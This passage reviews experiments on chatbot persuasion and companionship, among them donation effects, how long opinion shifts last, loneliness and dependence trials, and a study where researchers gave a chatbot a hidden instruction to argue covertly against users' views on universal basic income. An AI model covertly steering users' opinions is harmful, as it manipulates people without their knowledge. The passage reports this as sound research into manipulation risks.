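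Hackenburg and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. After the chat, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

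The effects on opinion had also mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The fall in conspiracy beliefs faded less, but it was last measured after only two months. Opinions about policy may also be less stable than beliefs about what happened.

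### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot for everyday use, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

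From 5 August to 28 September 2026, a randomly chosen group used a chatbot that had a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or a similar subject, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the person's own view of UBI. Two other groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

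| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions about UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error for the row above | -1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

All the figures measure movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. The covert effect of 1 point could easily be due to chance, though a change was just detectable in the combined score from three questions, which is a more sensitive measure.

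Part of the explanation is that the argument seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers chose a subject that could come up naturally in many conversations and, halfway through, added economic news and suggested questions to the home page.

But rarity can't explain the whole gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were much shorter, with a median of 54 words about UBI compared with 212 in the open chat.

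Timing probably matters too, because people answered the questions straight after the open conversation but may have seen the covert arguments weeks before answering. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point change lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect in the UK experiments, about 3 points would remain.

The contrast shows that a persuasion experiment can accurately measure the effect of a conversation without showing how much opinion would move in daily life, where such conversations may be rare. A chatbot's owner might still be able to sway its users. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the same chatbot, which either favoured social media or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. A company could also make its chatbot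 argue more often or more forcefully than this one did, at the risk of annoying users. Even the restrained version made people slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot (by 0.11 SD), although they did not send detectably fewer messages during the study.

### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by MIT and OpenAI researchers on how chatting every day affects people's feelings. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being without the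 chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use that causes harm).

Voice made people chat for longer, which is the clearest result of the random assignment. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one.

The most worrying result is that people who chatted more ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But this result did not come from random assignment, because people chose how long to chat. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, but that study was not randomised either.

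After adjusting for chatting time, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text. Those given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those with a free choice. These comparisons are less reliable because the version of the chatbot affected how long people chatted, so adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment. For example, six minutes a day was typical with the expressive voice, but a person who typed for that long was keener than most text users. Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole study, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season could be the reason.

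### Friendlier chatbots, and a break from AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to Llama-3.1-70B every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness by adjusting the model's internal calculations to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm.

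In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of chatting did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika, a chatbot designed as a companion, with word games. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that using Replika for 21 days had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming. The trial had only 183 people, so it would often have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

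Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI. Between May and July 2026, a random half stopped for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the break ended. The 14-day group also saw others in person more often, but their mood did not detectably improve.

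Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some wrote that during the break they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help instead, which could explain why they felt less lonely. However, 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this difference, but the effect is small, so some doubt remains.

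### Answering as the researchers seem to want

After eight minutes of hearing why a theory is false, participants who are asked to rate it again can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. Changes in answers that come from such guesses are called demand effects. Random assignment doesn't remove them, because only the treatment group gets this hint.

Demand effects probably explain little of the fall in conspiracy beliefs. Telling people outright that the AI would try to change their minds did not make the fall any larger. The version without facts is better evidence. It also told people that their theory was false, which gave them much the same hint about what the researchers wanted, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for months, though this supports only the small part of the effect that lasted. In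 the UBI experiment, demand effects could have widened the gap between the two methods, because people found the open conversation much more obviously persuasive than the covert one.

Feelings are harder to check because researchers mostly rely on what people report. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they were before and after daily chats for a week. Loneliness fell after each chat, but it also fell over the week in the control group, so answering the same question repeatedly may itself change people's answers. Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold chatbots and showed each person only one version, which makes it harder for participants to guess the answer researchers hope for.

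Zhao and colleagues asked their control group to give up AI for a day partly to reduce demand effects. But the 14-day group had made a much bigger effort and could earn an $80 bonus, compared with under $6 for the others, so they may have felt more pressure to report a benefit. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the control group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records are imprecise and don't cover other chatbots, so theself-reports and the records could both be right, but people may also have exaggerated how much they had changed.
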